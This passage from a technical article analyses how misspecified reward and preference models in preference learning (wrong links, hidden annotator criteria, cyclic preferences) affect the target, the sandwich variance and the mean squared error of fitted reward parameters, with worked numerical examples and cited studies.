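A wrong preference model has the same effect. The effect is mild in the three-response version of Case 2, where the fitted step between neighbours moves from about 0.71, when nearly all comparisons involve the outer pair, to 0.78, when nearly all involve adjacent pairs. In Case 3, the whole ranking depends on which pairs are compared most often. If the policy produces a, b and c with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the fitted order is a, c, b, because a beats b and that pair is the most common. The response ranked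 first becomes b if a is the rare one, or c if b is.

An analyst can keep the target fixed by defining it directly in terms of p*. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) does this for leaderboards of language models. Its possible targets include a model's average win rate against all the others, and the scores whose differences come closest to the true log-odds in squared distance. The analyst sets the weight of each pair in advance, so how often each pair is compared no longer affects the target, provided every pair has some chance of being compared. This gives the estimate a stable meaning but does not make it an estimate of the true reward.

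### When a wrong link spares the direction

A wrong link does less harm in some settings. Suppose the reward is linear, r* = θ*ᵀφ, as the model assumes, but preferences follow p* = F(θ*ᵀΔ) for some increasing link F that isn't logistic. The best-fitting parameter may then be θ̄ = cθ* with c > 0. In that case the relative weights of the features are correct and only their scale is wrong, which affects the penalised policy in the same way as changing β.

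Ruud (1983), in *Sufficient Conditions for the Consistency of Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, addressed this problem for models of choice among several options. Li and Duan (1989), in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*, proved a general version for an arbitrary true link. They require a loss that is convex in the linear predictor θᵀΔ, which the logistic loss is, and an expected loss with a proper minimiser. The demanding condition concerns the features: for every weight vector b,

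E[ bᵀΔ | θ*ᵀΔ ] must be linear in θ*ᵀΔ.

For pairwise comparisons, this means that if we group pairs by their true reward difference, the average difference in each feature within a group must be proportional to that group's reward difference.

To prove this, let u = θ*ᵀΔ be the true reward difference. The label depends on the features only through u, so variation in θᵀΔ among pairs with the same u can't help predict the label. Because the loss is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that replacing θᵀΔ with its average at each u never raises the expected loss. By the condition on the features, that average is a multiple of u, say cu. It has no constant term because swapping the two responses reverses the signs of both Δ and u. Since cu = (cθ*)ᵀΔ, for every θ there is a multiple of θ* that fits at least as well, and the minimiser must be one of these multiples.

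Feature differences satisfy the condition if their distribution is normal or, more generally, elliptically symmetric. Many text features don't satisfy it, because indicators such as "cites a source" take only a few values, some features occur only together, and length and its square are related nonlinearly.

For example, suppose correctness is worth 3 units of reward, a cited source 2 and politeness 1, and recording errors reverse 10% of the labels. Only correct answers cite sources, and people compare three kinds of pair:

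| Difference between the two responses | True reward gap | Log-odds with 10% flips |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 1 | 0.776 |
| Correctness | 3 | 1.833 |
| Correctness and a source | 5 | 2.139 |

Three weights can match three log-odds exactly, so the fitted weights are 0.78 for politeness, 1.83 for correctness and 2.139 − 1.833 = 0.31 for the source. A source is worth twice as much as politeness, but its fitted weight is less than half as large. Flips keep the log-odds below log 9, or 2.197, so a feature that appears only when the gap is already large can add very little to them. The condition on the features fails because the difference in sources is 0 at gaps of 1 and 3 but jumps to 1 at a gap of 5.

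The internal features of a language model are continuous, so they avoid the problem with indicator features, but ordinary training does not make them elliptically symmetric. *A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression* (Duan and Li, 1991) bounds the bias of least-squares regression when the linearity condition fails. Other methods avoid the problem by leaving the link unspecified. All of these results assume that a single linear reward drives the choices, so they do not cover cyclic preferences or a missing feature.

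### What one reward recovers from several hidden criteria

Annotators may also judge by different criteria that the data don't record. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such unrecorded influences hidden context, which includes the annotator's identity, the instructions and passing errors of judgement. Pooling the labels usually makes the preference model wrong, and the balance condition shows what the fitted reward then measures.

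If each response to a prompt has its own free score, its feature contributes 1 to Δ when the response is second in the pair and −1 when it is first. The condition then becomes one equation per response, which requires the response's average predicted probability of winning to equal its actual average win rate. The predicted average rises with the response's own score, so the scores rank the responses exactly by win rate. This average win rate is known in voting theory as the Borda count. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the equation back to Zermelo, who assumed that the Bradley–Terry model was right. Siththaranjan and colleagues apply the ranking result to preferences with hidden context.

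In one of their examples, 60% of annotators value response a at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Response b has a value of 3 for 90% of annotators and 1 for the rest, and all annotators value response c at 2. Each annotator picks the response they value more, so a beats b and c with probability 0.6 each, and b beats c with probability 0.9.

| Response | Average value | Borda count | Fitted reward (c = 0) |
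|---|---|---|---|
| a | 6.0 | (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3 = 0.57 | 1.03 |
| b | 2.8 | (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9)/3 = 0.60 | 1.17 |
| c | 2.0 | (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.33 | 0 |

Each count includes one comparison of the response with itself, which counts as one half. The fitted reward ranks b first, although a has more than twice the average value and most annotators prefer a to b. Response b's many wins over c raise its count, and the counts do not measure how much a is worth to the people who like it.

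Processing the labels before fitting can change the result. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers keep only the majority choice for each pair. The fit then ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority, which is the Copeland rule, and response a comes first. Because a now wins every comparison it is in, the fit also needs a penalty to keep a's score finite.

The Borda result holds in the limit of unlimited data and requires a model that can score each response independently of the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues also assume that all pairs are equally likely. Halpern and colleagues allow any distribution of responses, as long as both members of a pair are drawn independently from it, and weight each comparison by how often the opposing response occurs.

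If a single reward drives everyone's choices through an increasing link, the win rates under these conditions have the same order as the rewards, so the wrong link in Case 2 can't change the ranking. With several hidden criteria, the ranking depends on how often each opponent appears. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of annotator. The rewards for three responses are 6, 1 and 4 for one type, and 3, 9 and 4 for the other. The first two responses have equal shares of the data. Raising the third response's share from 0.02 to 0.04 moves the first response ahead of the second, although the second has the higher average reward.

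Shirali and colleagues found a similar reversal using a Pew Research Center survey question about buying an electric car, which 5,101 people answered. They estimated a reward for each answer in each of three political groups. A modest change in how often each answer appeared as an opponent changed which answer had the highest Borda count. They selected the question to illustrate the problem, so the result doesn't show how common such reversals are.

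Paraphrases can shift the weights in the same way. In the table above, adding two paraphrases of b that everyone considers equal to b raises a's Borda count to 0.58 and lowers b's to 0.56, so a moves into first place. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia and co-workers that gives less weight to responses that are similar to many others. The correction requires the analyst to choose a measure of similarity between responses.

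If pairs are not drawn independently, the count can be even more misleading. *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity* (2025) simulated comparisons in which items mostly met others of similar strength. Scores based on Borda counts ranked the items poorly in all three scenarios, because they reflected each item's success against its usual opponents. A fitted model from the Bradley–Terry family did best in the one scenario where its assumptions were true.

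If each response has a free score and every annotator prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher reward. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem by Ge and co-workers that linear rewards can violate this under the logistic loss and many other convex losses. A linear reward uses the same weights for all comparisons, so the more influential comparisons can override a unanimous preference.

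A trained reward model does not meet the conditions exactly, but a hidden criterion can still affect its scores, as Siththaranjan and colleagues show with Anthropic's HH data. Half the labels in this dataset record which response is more helpful, and half record which is more harmless. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness labels and 25.1% for the model trained on both. The intermediate figure is consistent with averaging over hidden criteria, but it is not a test of the Borda formula, because the model also had to generalise to new prompts.

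Another possible target is the average value of each response across annotators. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average value when the hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every response, under a mild condition on that distribution. In general, no method can recover even the ranking by average value from anonymous comparisons. Suppose a response is worth 3 to half the annotators and −1 to the other half, and the alternative is worth 0 to everyone. The choices split evenly, as they would if the values were 1 and −3. The average is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second, so any rule based only on the choices must rank the responses incorrectly in at least one case.

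## How does a wrong model change the variance of the estimate?

As the number of comparisons n grows, the estimate converges to θ̄, the best-fitting parameter. For finite n it varies around θ̄, and the formula I(θ*)⁻¹/n gives its variance only when both models are right. A more general formula holds in every case and includes an extra source of variance, which comes from the choice of pairs rather than from the people who label them.

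### The sandwich covariance

The estimate θ̂ solves the sample version of the balance condition, so the average of (Z − p_θ̂)Δ over the n comparisons is zero. For large n, θ̂ lies close to θ̄, and a straight-line approximation around θ̄ gives

0 ≈ [average of (Z − p̄)Δ] − A(θ̂ − θ̄), with A = E[p̄(1 − p̄)ΔΔᵀ].

The matrix A is the expected curvature of the loss at θ̄. Solving for the estimation error gives

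θ̂ − θ̄ ≈ A⁻¹ · [average of (Z − p̄)Δ].

Each term in the average has mean zero, because θ̄ satisfies the balance condition E[(p* − p̄)Δ] = 0. Its covariance is B = E[(Z − p̄)²ΔΔᵀ], and averaging n independent terms divides this by n. The covariance of the estimate is therefore

Var(θ̂) ≈ A⁻¹BA⁻¹/n.

Statisticians call this the sandwich covariance, because B sits between two copies of A⁻¹. Gao and Ding (2026), in *Misspecified regressions with mixed regressors*, credit Huber (1967) and White (1982) with showing that a misspecified model requires sandwich standard errors. Ye and colleagues show that the average of θ̂ differs from θ̄ only by order 1/n, while the standard error is of order 1/√n, so the estimates do scatter around θ̄.

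If the models are correct, p̄ equals p* for every pair, B equals A, and the sandwich variance simplifies to A⁻¹/n, the inverse Fisher information divided by n. We call this the usual variance. Software that assumes the models are correct reports it even when they are wrong.

### Label noise and fit error

For a given pair of responses, Z is a yes-or-no variable that equals 1 with probability p*. Its expected squared distance from p̄ is its own variance plus the squared distance between p* and p̄:

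E[(Z − p̄)² | pair] = p*(1 − p*) + (p* − p̄)².

Putting this into B gives

B = E[p*(1 − p*)ΔΔᵀ] + E[(p* − p̄)²ΔΔᵀ].

The first term is label noise, which exists because another person, or the same person on another day, might have chosen differently. The second term contains the squared fit error and is zero when the model reproduces every preference probability. Both terms contribute to Var(θ̂) in proportion to 1/n, so collecting more comparisons shrinks both without changing their shares of the variance. The fit-error term therefore differs from bias, which more data does not reduce.

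In case 3, the cycle with probabilities of 0.8, p̄ = 0.5 for every pair. The factor multiplying ΔΔᵀ in B is therefore always 0.25, which is the sum of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 from label noise and 0.3² = 0.09 from squared fit error. The fit error accounts for 36% of the variance.

Fixing the score of a at zero leaves the scores of b and c to estimate. The three pairs are equally common, so E[ΔΔᵀ] has 2/3 on the diagonal and −1/3 off it, and its inverse has 2 on the diagonal and 1 off it. Since A and B both equal 0.25 · E[ΔΔᵀ], the sandwich covariance is four times that inverse, divided by n. Each fitted gap has a variance of 8/n, of which 5.12/n comes from label noise and 2.88/n from the fit error.

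In Case 1, where length is the only feature, θ̄ = 0 and p̄ is again 0.5 for every pair. The squared length differences for the three pairs are 1, 1 and 4, which average 2, so A = B = 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 and the variance is (0.5/0.5²)/n = 2/n. The fit error has magnitude 0.381 on the two adjacent pairs and is zero on the outer one. It contributes (0.145 + 0.145 + 0)/3 = 0.097 to B, or about 19% of the total. This share is smaller than in Case 3 because the outer pair, which the model fits perfectly, has the largest length difference and so the largest weight.

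A wrong link can cause a large bias but almost no extra variance. In Case 2, the estimated gap is wrong by 0.584, but the fit error is zero, so B contains only label noise. In the version with rewards 0, 1 and 2, the fit errors are about 0.009, and their squares make up less than 0.1% of the variance.

### Why the choice of pairs adds variance

The best-fitting parameter of a wrong model depends on which pairs people compare. This affects even a single study, because each sample of n comparisons has its own mix of pairs. The best fit changes with that mix from one sample to the next, and the estimate changes with it.

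Take Case 1 with 300 comparisons. On average each of the three pairs appears 100 times, but one sample might contain 110 comparisons of lengths 0 and 1, only 90 of lengths 1 and 2, and 100 of lengths 0 and 2. Now remove the label noise by replacing every label with its true probability. The balance condition for this sample is

110(0.881 − σ(θ)) + 90(0.119 − σ(θ)) + 200(0.5 − σ(2θ)) = 0,

and its solution is about 0.05, not 0. The extra comparisons of lengths 0 and 1, in which the longer response usually wins, tilt the fit upwards. With squared length in the model, the uneven counts would have no effect.

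The same thing happens when people are perfectly consistent. Suppose that in Case 3 a always beats b, b always beats c and c always beats a. Repeating a comparison would never change its label, so the label noise is zero. The fit error rises to 0.5 and its square to 0.25, which accounts for the entire factor in B. The variance of a fitted gap is still 8/n, but all of it now comes from random variation in which pairs are sampled.

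Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations I*, work out this effect for linear regression. In their illustration, two small data sets lie exactly on the same curve, with no noise at all. A straight line fitted to one differs from a straight line fitted to the other, because the points sit at different places along the curve. When the points lie on a straight line instead, the two fits coincide. The general identity behind the picture is

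Var(θ̂) = E[Var(θ̂ | pairs)] + Var(E[θ̂ | pairs]),

written here for comparisons. The first part is the scatter that remains with the pairs held fixed, and the second is the movement of the noise-free fit as the pairs change.

*Models as Approximations II* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016) extends the result to regression in general, including yes-or-no outcomes fitted by maximum likelihood. It defines a parameter as well specified if its best-fitting value is the same for every distribution of the inputs. Under that definition, the random mix of pairs adds variance if and only if θ̄ depends on how often people compare each pair.

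### Within and between prompts

The fit-error term involves only p*, p̄ and Δ, so its formula is the same whether p̄ differs from p* because the reward lacks a feature, the link has the wrong shape, or no reward exists.

The next example has the same numbers as Case 3 but a different cause. Suppose two kinds of prompt are equally common. People prefer a long answer to a short one with probability 0.8 for the first kind, and the short one with probability 0.8 for the second. Preferences follow Bradley–Terry exactly, with a reward gap of 1.386 in favor of the preferred answer. The analyst models the reward as θ × length, with the same θ for all prompts, so the reward model is wrong but the preference model is right. The reference policy writes long and short answers equally often, and their lengths differ by one unit.

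The best fit is θ̄ = 0 because the two kinds of prompt cancel. When the answers differ in length, the fit error is 0.3 in size and the factor in B is again 0.16 + 0.09. Half of all pairs have equal lengths and carry no information, so A = B = 0.125 and the variance is 0.125/(0.125²n) = 8/n. The fit error contributes 36% of this variance. An analyst given only these figures could not tell whether they came from the missing interaction between length and prompt or from the cycle in Case 3.

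The two situations do differ in where the variation arises. Write g = (p* − p̄)Δ for the average pull of a pair on the estimate, and m(X) for the mean of g over the responses that π_ref might write for prompt X. The fit-error term is the covariance of g, and it splits into

E[(p* − p̄)²ΔΔᵀ] = E[(g − m(X))(g − m(X))ᵀ] + E[m(X)m(X)ᵀ].

The first part, which Ye and colleagues call H, measures variation within a prompt, which arises because the reference policy could have generated other responses. The second measures variation between prompts, which arises because the data set could have contained other prompts. The balance condition makes g average to zero over the whole data distribution, but not for each prompt separately.

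All three numerical cases have a single prompt, so m(X) = 0 and the entire fit-error term is within-prompt variation. In the example with two kinds of prompt, g is 0.3 when the answers differ in length and 0 when they don't, for prompts of the first kind. Its mean is 0.15. For the second kind, the signs reverse. The within-prompt part and the between-prompt part then both equal 0.0225, so the 36% share divides into 18% and 18%:

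| Source of variance | Case 3 | Two kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise | 5.12/n | 5.12/n |
| Fit error, within a prompt | 2.88/n | 1.44/n |
| Fit error, between prompts | 0 | 1.44/n |
| Total | 8/n | 8/n |

Anyone who knows π_ref can generate any number of further responses to the same prompts without human labels, and Ye and colleagues use this to remove the within-prompt part. They also point out that this part is zero when π_ref is deterministic. The between-prompt part can be reduced only by adding more prompts.

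The between-prompt part also depends on what counts as a repetition of the study. If the prompts are a fixed list and the target is the best fit for that list, a repetition uses the same prompts with new responses and new labels, so the estimate varies less. Gao and Ding prove that when some inputs to a regression are random and others are fixed, the sandwich estimate of the variance is too large on average, and the excess is the contribution from the fixed inputs. Their work concerns experiments with random treatments and fixed participant characteristics, but the mathematics also applies to random responses to fixed prompts. In the example, the sandwich gives 8/n, while the variance for a fixed list with equal numbers of both kinds of prompt is 5.12/n + 1.44/n = 6.56/n. For a system that will be used on new prompts, 8/n is the relevant figure.

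An error in the other direction occurs when the analyst treats several comparisons from the same prompt as independent. Comparisons that share a prompt share m(X), so with k comparisons per prompt, and fresh responses each time, the between-prompt contribution to the variance is k times as large for the same total n. Four comparisons per prompt raise the variance in the example from 8/n to 5.12/n + 1.44/n + 4 × 1.44/n = 12.32/n. The cluster-robust version of the sandwich corrects the error by summing the gradients within each prompt before computing B. A model with zero fit error would not have this problem, because m(X) would be zero for every prompt.

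### Inflated compared with what?

Whether a wrong model inflates the variance depends on what it is compared with. A wrong model adds a positive term to B, but it also changes the label noise and the curvature, because p* and p̄ both differ from what they would be under a correct model.

One comparison is with the usual variance A⁻¹/n. Subtracting p̄(1 − p̄) from p*(1 − p*) + (p* − p̄)² and simplifying gives

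B − A = E[(p* − p̄)(1 − 2p̄)ΔΔᵀ].

The factor's sign depends on whether the fitted probabilities are too extreme. If the model gives the better response a probability of 0.9 and people prefer it with probability 0.7, the factor is (−0.2)(−0.8) = 0.16 and the pair raises B above A. If the fitted probability is 0.7 and the true one is 0.9, the factor is (0.2)(−0.4) = −0.08 and the pair lowers B below A.

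Suppose the only feature is the number of examples an answer gives. Half the comparisons are between answers with none and one, and half between answers with none and three. Preferences follow Bradley–Terry, but the true reward is not proportional to the number of examples:

| True rewards for 0, 1 and 3 examples | θ̄ | Fit error, 1 against 0 | Fit error, 3 against 0 | Usual variance | Sandwich variance |
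|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 2 | 0.90 | 0.170 | −0.057 | 2.72/n | 4.11/n |
| 0, 0, 2 | 0.54 | −0.133 | 0.044 | 1.37/n | 1.15/n |

In the first row, examples after the first add nothing to the true reward, but the fitted reward keeps rising. For the pairs with the largest feature difference, the model therefore predicts 0.937 where the true probability is 0.881. The usual variance is a third too small. In the second row, the fitted probability for those pairs is too close to one half, and the usual variance is 19% too large.

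Linear regression follows a different rule. Buja and colleagues show that its usual standard error is too small if the fit errors or the noise are largest at the extremes of a feature, and too large if they are largest near the feature's centre. The discrepancy can be any size in either direction. This rule would not distinguish the two rows above, because in both the fit error is three times as large on the pairs with the smaller difference. The rules differ because linear regression estimates one noise level from the residuals, whereas logistic regression ties each pair's noise level to its fitted probability.

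Buja and colleagues fitted a linear regression to homelessness in 505 census tracts in Los Angeles, and the ratio of the sandwich standard error to the usual one ranged from 0.58 for median income to 1.84 for the share of industrial property. After they transformed each feature to spread its values evenly over a bounded range, all the ratios fell between 0.97 and 1.07. They argue that usual standard errors are more often too small than too large, since curves tend to depart from straight lines most at the extremes. This evidence is about linear regression, and the argument doesn't transfer directly to a preference model.

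The usual variance is exactly right in the three small cases. In cases 1 and 3, p̄ = 0.5 for every pair, so the factor 1 − 2p̄ is zero. Case 2 has no fit error. Checking only whether A and B agree, which is the basis of White's information matrix test, would therefore reveal no problem in any of the three.

Without flipped labels, the model would be correct and the estimated gap in Case 2 would have a variance of 9.52/n. With 10% of labels flipped, the variance is lower, at 1/(0.805 × 0.195n) = 6.36/n. Flips make the labels noisier, raising their variance from 0.881 × 0.119 = 0.105 to 0.805 × 0.195 = 0.157. But they also lower the fitted gap from 2 to 1.416, where the logistic curve is steeper and a given error in the win rate causes a smaller error in the gap. The second effect outweighs the first because it enters through A, which appears twice in the sandwich.

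An analyst who knows the flip rate could instead fit the correct link, 0.1 + 0.8σ(t). The estimate would then converge to the true gap of 2, but its variance would be 0.157/[n(0.8 × 0.105)²] = 22.3/n, more than three times the variance under the wrong link.

Correcting the reward also increases the variance. In Case 1, the wrong model estimates the gap between lengths 0 and 1 with a variance of 2/n. Adding squared length as a feature gives the model a second weight to estimate and moves its probabilities on the adjacent pairs from 0.5 to 0.881 and 0.119. The variance of the estimated gap then rises to 16.8/n. The wrong model's variance is small because it estimates one number, θ, which happens to be zero.

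Suppose two estimators of the same θ̄ use the same reward model and the same n labels, but one lacks some or all of the fit-error term in B. Its variance is never higher in any direction, because both estimators have the same A and its B is smaller by a positive semidefinite matrix. Ye and colleagues make this comparison in the theorem showing that their method reduces variance. The difference between the two covariances is A⁻¹HA⁻¹/n, apart from smaller terms and an error from their second preference model. Their result does not imply that a misspecified model has a higher variance than a correct one.

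| Fitted gap | Sandwich variance | Usual variance | Fit-error term removed | Correct model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, lengths 0 and 1 | 2/n | 2/n | 1.61/n | 16.8/n |
| Case 2, two responses | 6.36/n | 6.36/n | 6.36/n | 22.3/n |
| Case 3, any pair | 8/n | 8/n | 5.12/n | No reward exists |

A small variance has limited value when the estimate centres on the wrong parameter. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error of θ̂ in Case 1 is √0.002 = 0.045, and a 95% confidence interval is roughly 0 ± 0.09. The interval is valid for θ̄, but θ̄ is not the effect of length on the reward. David Freedman made this objection to robust standard errors in 2006. As Gao and Ding summarise it, such standard errors can approximate an estimate's uncertainty without making the estimated parameter meaningful. Buja and colleagues reply that the parameter is not wrong in itself but needs a useful interpretation.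 For linear regression, they interpret it as a weighted average of the slopes between pairs of observations. By analogy, θ̄ in Case 1 summarises whether longer answers win more often across this mix of pairs.

### Estimating the variance from data

We can estimate the sandwich by replacing θ̄ with θ̂ and the expectations in A and B with averages over the data. This doesn't require knowing p*, because the squared errors (Z − p_θ̂)² are observable. Another option is the bootstrap, which involves repeatedly drawing n records with replacement from the original data, refitting the model to each new data set and measuring the scatter of the estimates.

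When the model is wrong, the bootstrap has to resample each prompt together with its two responses and label. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) explains that, for regression in general, holding the inputs fixed is incorrect under misspecification because the best approximation depends on their distribution. If the original pairs were kept and new labels drawn from the fitted probabilities, the spread of the estimates would reproduce the usual variance A⁻¹/n. If prompts recur, the bootstrap has to resample whole prompts with all their comparisons.

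Buja and colleagues note that sandwich estimates are accurate only in large samples, can be less efficient than the usual variance estimates when the model is right, and are more sensitive to outlying observations. With comparison data, the labels cannot be outliers because Z − p̄ always lies between −1 and 1, but a few pairs with very large feature differences can still dominate the estimate of B.

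The total variance is therefore easy to estimate, but it is hard to separate into label noise and fit error because p* cannot be observed with only one label per pair. In Case 3, every squared error is close to 0.25 whether the cycle is strong, weak or absent, so the estimate of B would be the same if everyone were indifferent.

A second label on the same pair, from an independently chosen person, supplies the missing information. If the labels are Z and Z′, then

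E[(Z − p̄)(Z′ − p̄) | pair] = (p* − p̄)²,

because the independent noise in the two labels averages out of the product. In Case 3, two people agree about a pair with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The product is 0.25 when they agree and −0.25 when they disagree, so its average is 0.25 × (0.68 − 0.32) = 0.09, the squared fit error. Averaging the product times ΔΔᵀ over many such pairs estimates the whole fit-error term. Where repeated labels are unavailable, the split requires a second and more flexible model of p*, and is only as good as that model.

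### Strong preferences

The factor p̄(1 − p̄) in A approaches zero as the fitted preference approaches certainty. Since the estimation error is A⁻¹ times the average of (Z − p̄)Δ, a small A magnifies errors from any cause. For a single pair with Δ = 1, an error of 0.01 in the observed win rate moves the estimated gap by 0.04 when the true probability is 0.5, by about 0.10 when it is 0.881, and by about 0.57 when it is 0.982.

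When the models are right, part of this effect cancels because labels on lopsided pairs are also less noisy. B then shrinks along with A, and the variance grows only in proportion to 1/A. When a model is wrong, B may not shrink as much. Suppose the weights learned from other comparisons imply a gap of 4 for some pair, which gives a fitted probability of 0.982, but 10% of the labels are flipped. If the true gap is also 4, the recorded labels favour the better response with probability 0.886. The expected squared error for this pair is 0.1106, made up of 0.1013 from label noise and 0.0093 from squared fit error. The pair contributes only 0.0177 to A, so it adds more than six times as much to B as the usual variance formula assumes. Most of the excess is label noise beyond what the logistic link implies for a gap of 4.

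Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, trace the effect on pairs that people never compared. Suppose the data give a probability of 0.99 that a beats c and 0.02 that c beats b. Under Bradley–Terry the log-odds add, so a should beat b with probability 0.67. Two training runs then learn slightly different values for the first pair, 0.9999 and 0.9801, and both learn 0.02 for the second. For a against b, the first run implies 0.995 and the second 0.50. (The paper prints 0.96 for the first run, but its formula gives 0.995.)

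Their measure of sensitivity is the rate at which the unseen probability q changes with the learned probability p. For Bradley–Terry it can be written as

q(1 − q)/(p(1 − p)),

which is 0.221/0.0099, or about 22, in the example. The denominator is the same factor that makes A small. Xu and Kankanhalli study given changes in the learned probabilities and not sampling error, but changes of this size are easily within the range of sampling error. With 100 labels on a pair whose true probability is 0.99, the standard error of the observed win rate is √(0.0099/100), or about 0.01.

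Strong preferences also make the sandwich formula less reliable. In the expansion by Ye and colleagues, the terms the formula leaves out are of order d^(3/2)/(n^(3/2)λ²), where d is the number of weights and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of A. If λ falls by a factor of ten, n must rise by a factor of about 22 to keep this bound the same.

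## How do bias and variance add up to mean squared error?

The mean squared error (MSE) of an estimate is its variance plus its squared bias, and the bias depends on which target the estimate is compared with. When the model is wrong, there are two natural targets, so "MSE" can mean two different errors.

One target is the best-fitting parameter θ̄. The estimate θ̂ scatters around it with the sandwich covariance, and its average differs from θ̄ only by order 1/n, so

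E‖θ̂ − θ̄‖² ≈ trace(A⁻¹BA⁻¹)/n.

This error goes to zero as n grows, however wrong the model is. The other target is the true parameter θ*, and the distance between the two targets then stays in the error:

E‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≈ trace(A⁻¹BA⁻¹)/n + ‖θ̄ − θ*‖².

If the model is too small to contain a θ*, we can compare a fitted reward gap with the true gap in the same way.

| Case | MSE around the best-fitting gap | MSE around the true gap |
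|---|---|---|
| 1: wrong reward, lengths 0 and 1 | 2/n | 4 + 2/n |
| 2: flipped labels, two responses | 6.36/n | 0.342 + 6.36/n |
| 3: cycle, any pair | 8/n | Undefined |

The last entry is undefined because Case 3 has no true reward gap.

Ye and colleagues prove that their method lowers a misspecified reward model's MSE around θ̄. Their theorem bounds the distance between the average estimate and θ̄ by a constant times d/(nλ), where d is the number of weights and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of A. A method could halve this MSE without bringing the estimate noticeably closer to the true reward.

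### Flipped labels

In Case 2, flipping 10% of the labels lowers the fitted gap from 2 to 1.416. The square of this bias is the 0.342 in the table. Without flips, the MSE would be 9.52/n.

With 1,000 comparisons, the MSE is 0.348 with flips and 0.0095 without. Nearly all of the 0.348 is squared bias, so ten times as many labels would reduce it only to 0.343.

According to the formulas, flipped labels give a lower mean squared error in very small samples, because flips lower the variance of the fitted gap. The two errors are equal when 3.16/n = 0.342, or at about nine comparisons. But large-sample formulas are unreliable with so few comparisons. With ten, a unanimous vote makes the estimate infinite 28% of the time without flips and 11% of the time with them.

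Adding half a vote to each side keeps the estimate finite. With ten comparisons, the exact MSE of this estimate, summed over all possible vote counts, is 0.65 without flips and 0.96 with them, while the formulas give 0.95 and 0.98. With five comparisons, the exact values are 0.72 and 1.26, so the flipped labels have the higher MSE even though the formulas give them the lower one.

Fitting the correct link, with a known flip rate, removes the bias but raises the variance to 22.3/n. By the same formulas, the correct link gives a smaller mean squared error than the wrong link only when there are more than about 47 comparisons.

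### How large should the reward model be?

Case 1 involves a similar choice between two reward models. The middle response is better than the shortest by 2, but a model with reward proportional to length estimates this gap as zero on average, with an MSE of 4 + 2/n for n comparisons. A model with a separately fitted score for each response has a bias that vanishes as n grows and an MSE of about 16.8/n. The two MSEs are equal at about four comparisons, so the larger model is better for any data set of practical size.

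The choice is harder when the small model is only slightly wrong. If the middle response is better by 0.2 instead of 2, the MSE of the linear model is 0.04 + 2/n and that of the free scores is about 8.07/n, so the linear model has the smaller error up to about 150 comparisons. In general, a larger model has the smaller MSE when n exceeds the extra variance per comparison divided by the squared bias it removes.

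This rule needs a true reward. We can make the same trade using the expected loss on new comparisons, which is defined even when no reward exists. Near θ̄ the expected loss is shaped like a bowl with curvature A, so an estimate that misses θ̄ adds ½(θ̂ − θ̄)ᵀA(θ̂ − θ̄) to it. Averaging over data sets gives

expected loss ≈ loss of the true probabilities + average divergence at θ̄ + trace(A⁻¹B)/(2n).

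If the model is correct, the divergence is zero, B equals A and the last term is d/(2n), so each additional weight adds 1/(2n). In the example with a gap of 0.2, the linear model's average divergence is 0.0033, and removing it takes one more weight. Adding that weight is worthwhile once 1/(2n) falls below 0.0033, which again happens at about 150 comparisons.

Enlarging a model cannot raise the divergence at θ̄, because the old parameters remain available. But it can increase the error in a particular reward gap, because the new best fit balances errors over all pairs.

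### Leaving the link unspecified

If the link is in doubt, an analyst can estimate it along with the reward. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, does this for methods that learn a policy directly. The target is the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose average divergence from π_ref stays within a fixed budget. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, this policy π* satisfies

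r*(x, y) = β · log( π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) ) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The prompt term cancels when we compare two responses. If t is the log-ratio of the second response minus that of the first, the preference probability is Ψ(t), where Ψ is the unknown link with β absorbed into it. Econometricians call this a single-index model, because the prompt and both responses affect the choice only through the single number t.

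The data can't determine the scale of t, because stretching t and Ψ together leaves the preference probabilities unchanged. Kallus sets the scale afterwards, so that the learned policy uses exactly its divergence budget. A nonlinear transformation of t could also fit the data if it preserved the order of all pairs. But with three responses, the gap between the first and third must equal the sum of the two gaps in between, which rules out such a transformation if the responses are varied enough. This condition doesn't exist with only two responses, as in Case 2, so the gap can't be recovered at all when the link is unspecified.

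Kallus proposes three ways to fit the model:

- *Profiling* finds the best non-decreasing link for each candidate policy and keeps the policy with the highest likelihood. Kallus proves that it converges but gives no rate.
- *Orthogonalisation* estimates the link by smoothing the labels against t and then uses the result in the likelihood. Small errors in the estimated link affect the policy only to second order.
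- *Ranking* compares pairs of responses with other pairs. It chooses the policy that most often gives a higher t to a pair whose second response won than to a pair whose first response won.

For simple policy classes, such as those with a fixed number of parameters, the last two methods have errors of at most order √(log n/n). Not knowing the link therefore worsens the rate by little more than a logarithmic factor, although the constants can be larger. The rate worsens more for richer classes. In one setting from Kallus, the guaranteed error falls as n^(−1/4) with orthogonalisation and n^(−1/12) with ranking, ignoring logarithms. Halving the bound would take 16 times as much data with orthogonalisation and 4,096 times as much with ranking.

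These guarantees assume that the policy class contains π*. They therefore relax the assumption about the link but still assume a correct reward model, since a class that can't express π* can't express the true reward either. Orthogonalisation also leaves the sign of t undetermined, and with the wrong sign the policy would favour the worst responses. Kallus fixes the sign by checking whether t correlates positively with the labels.

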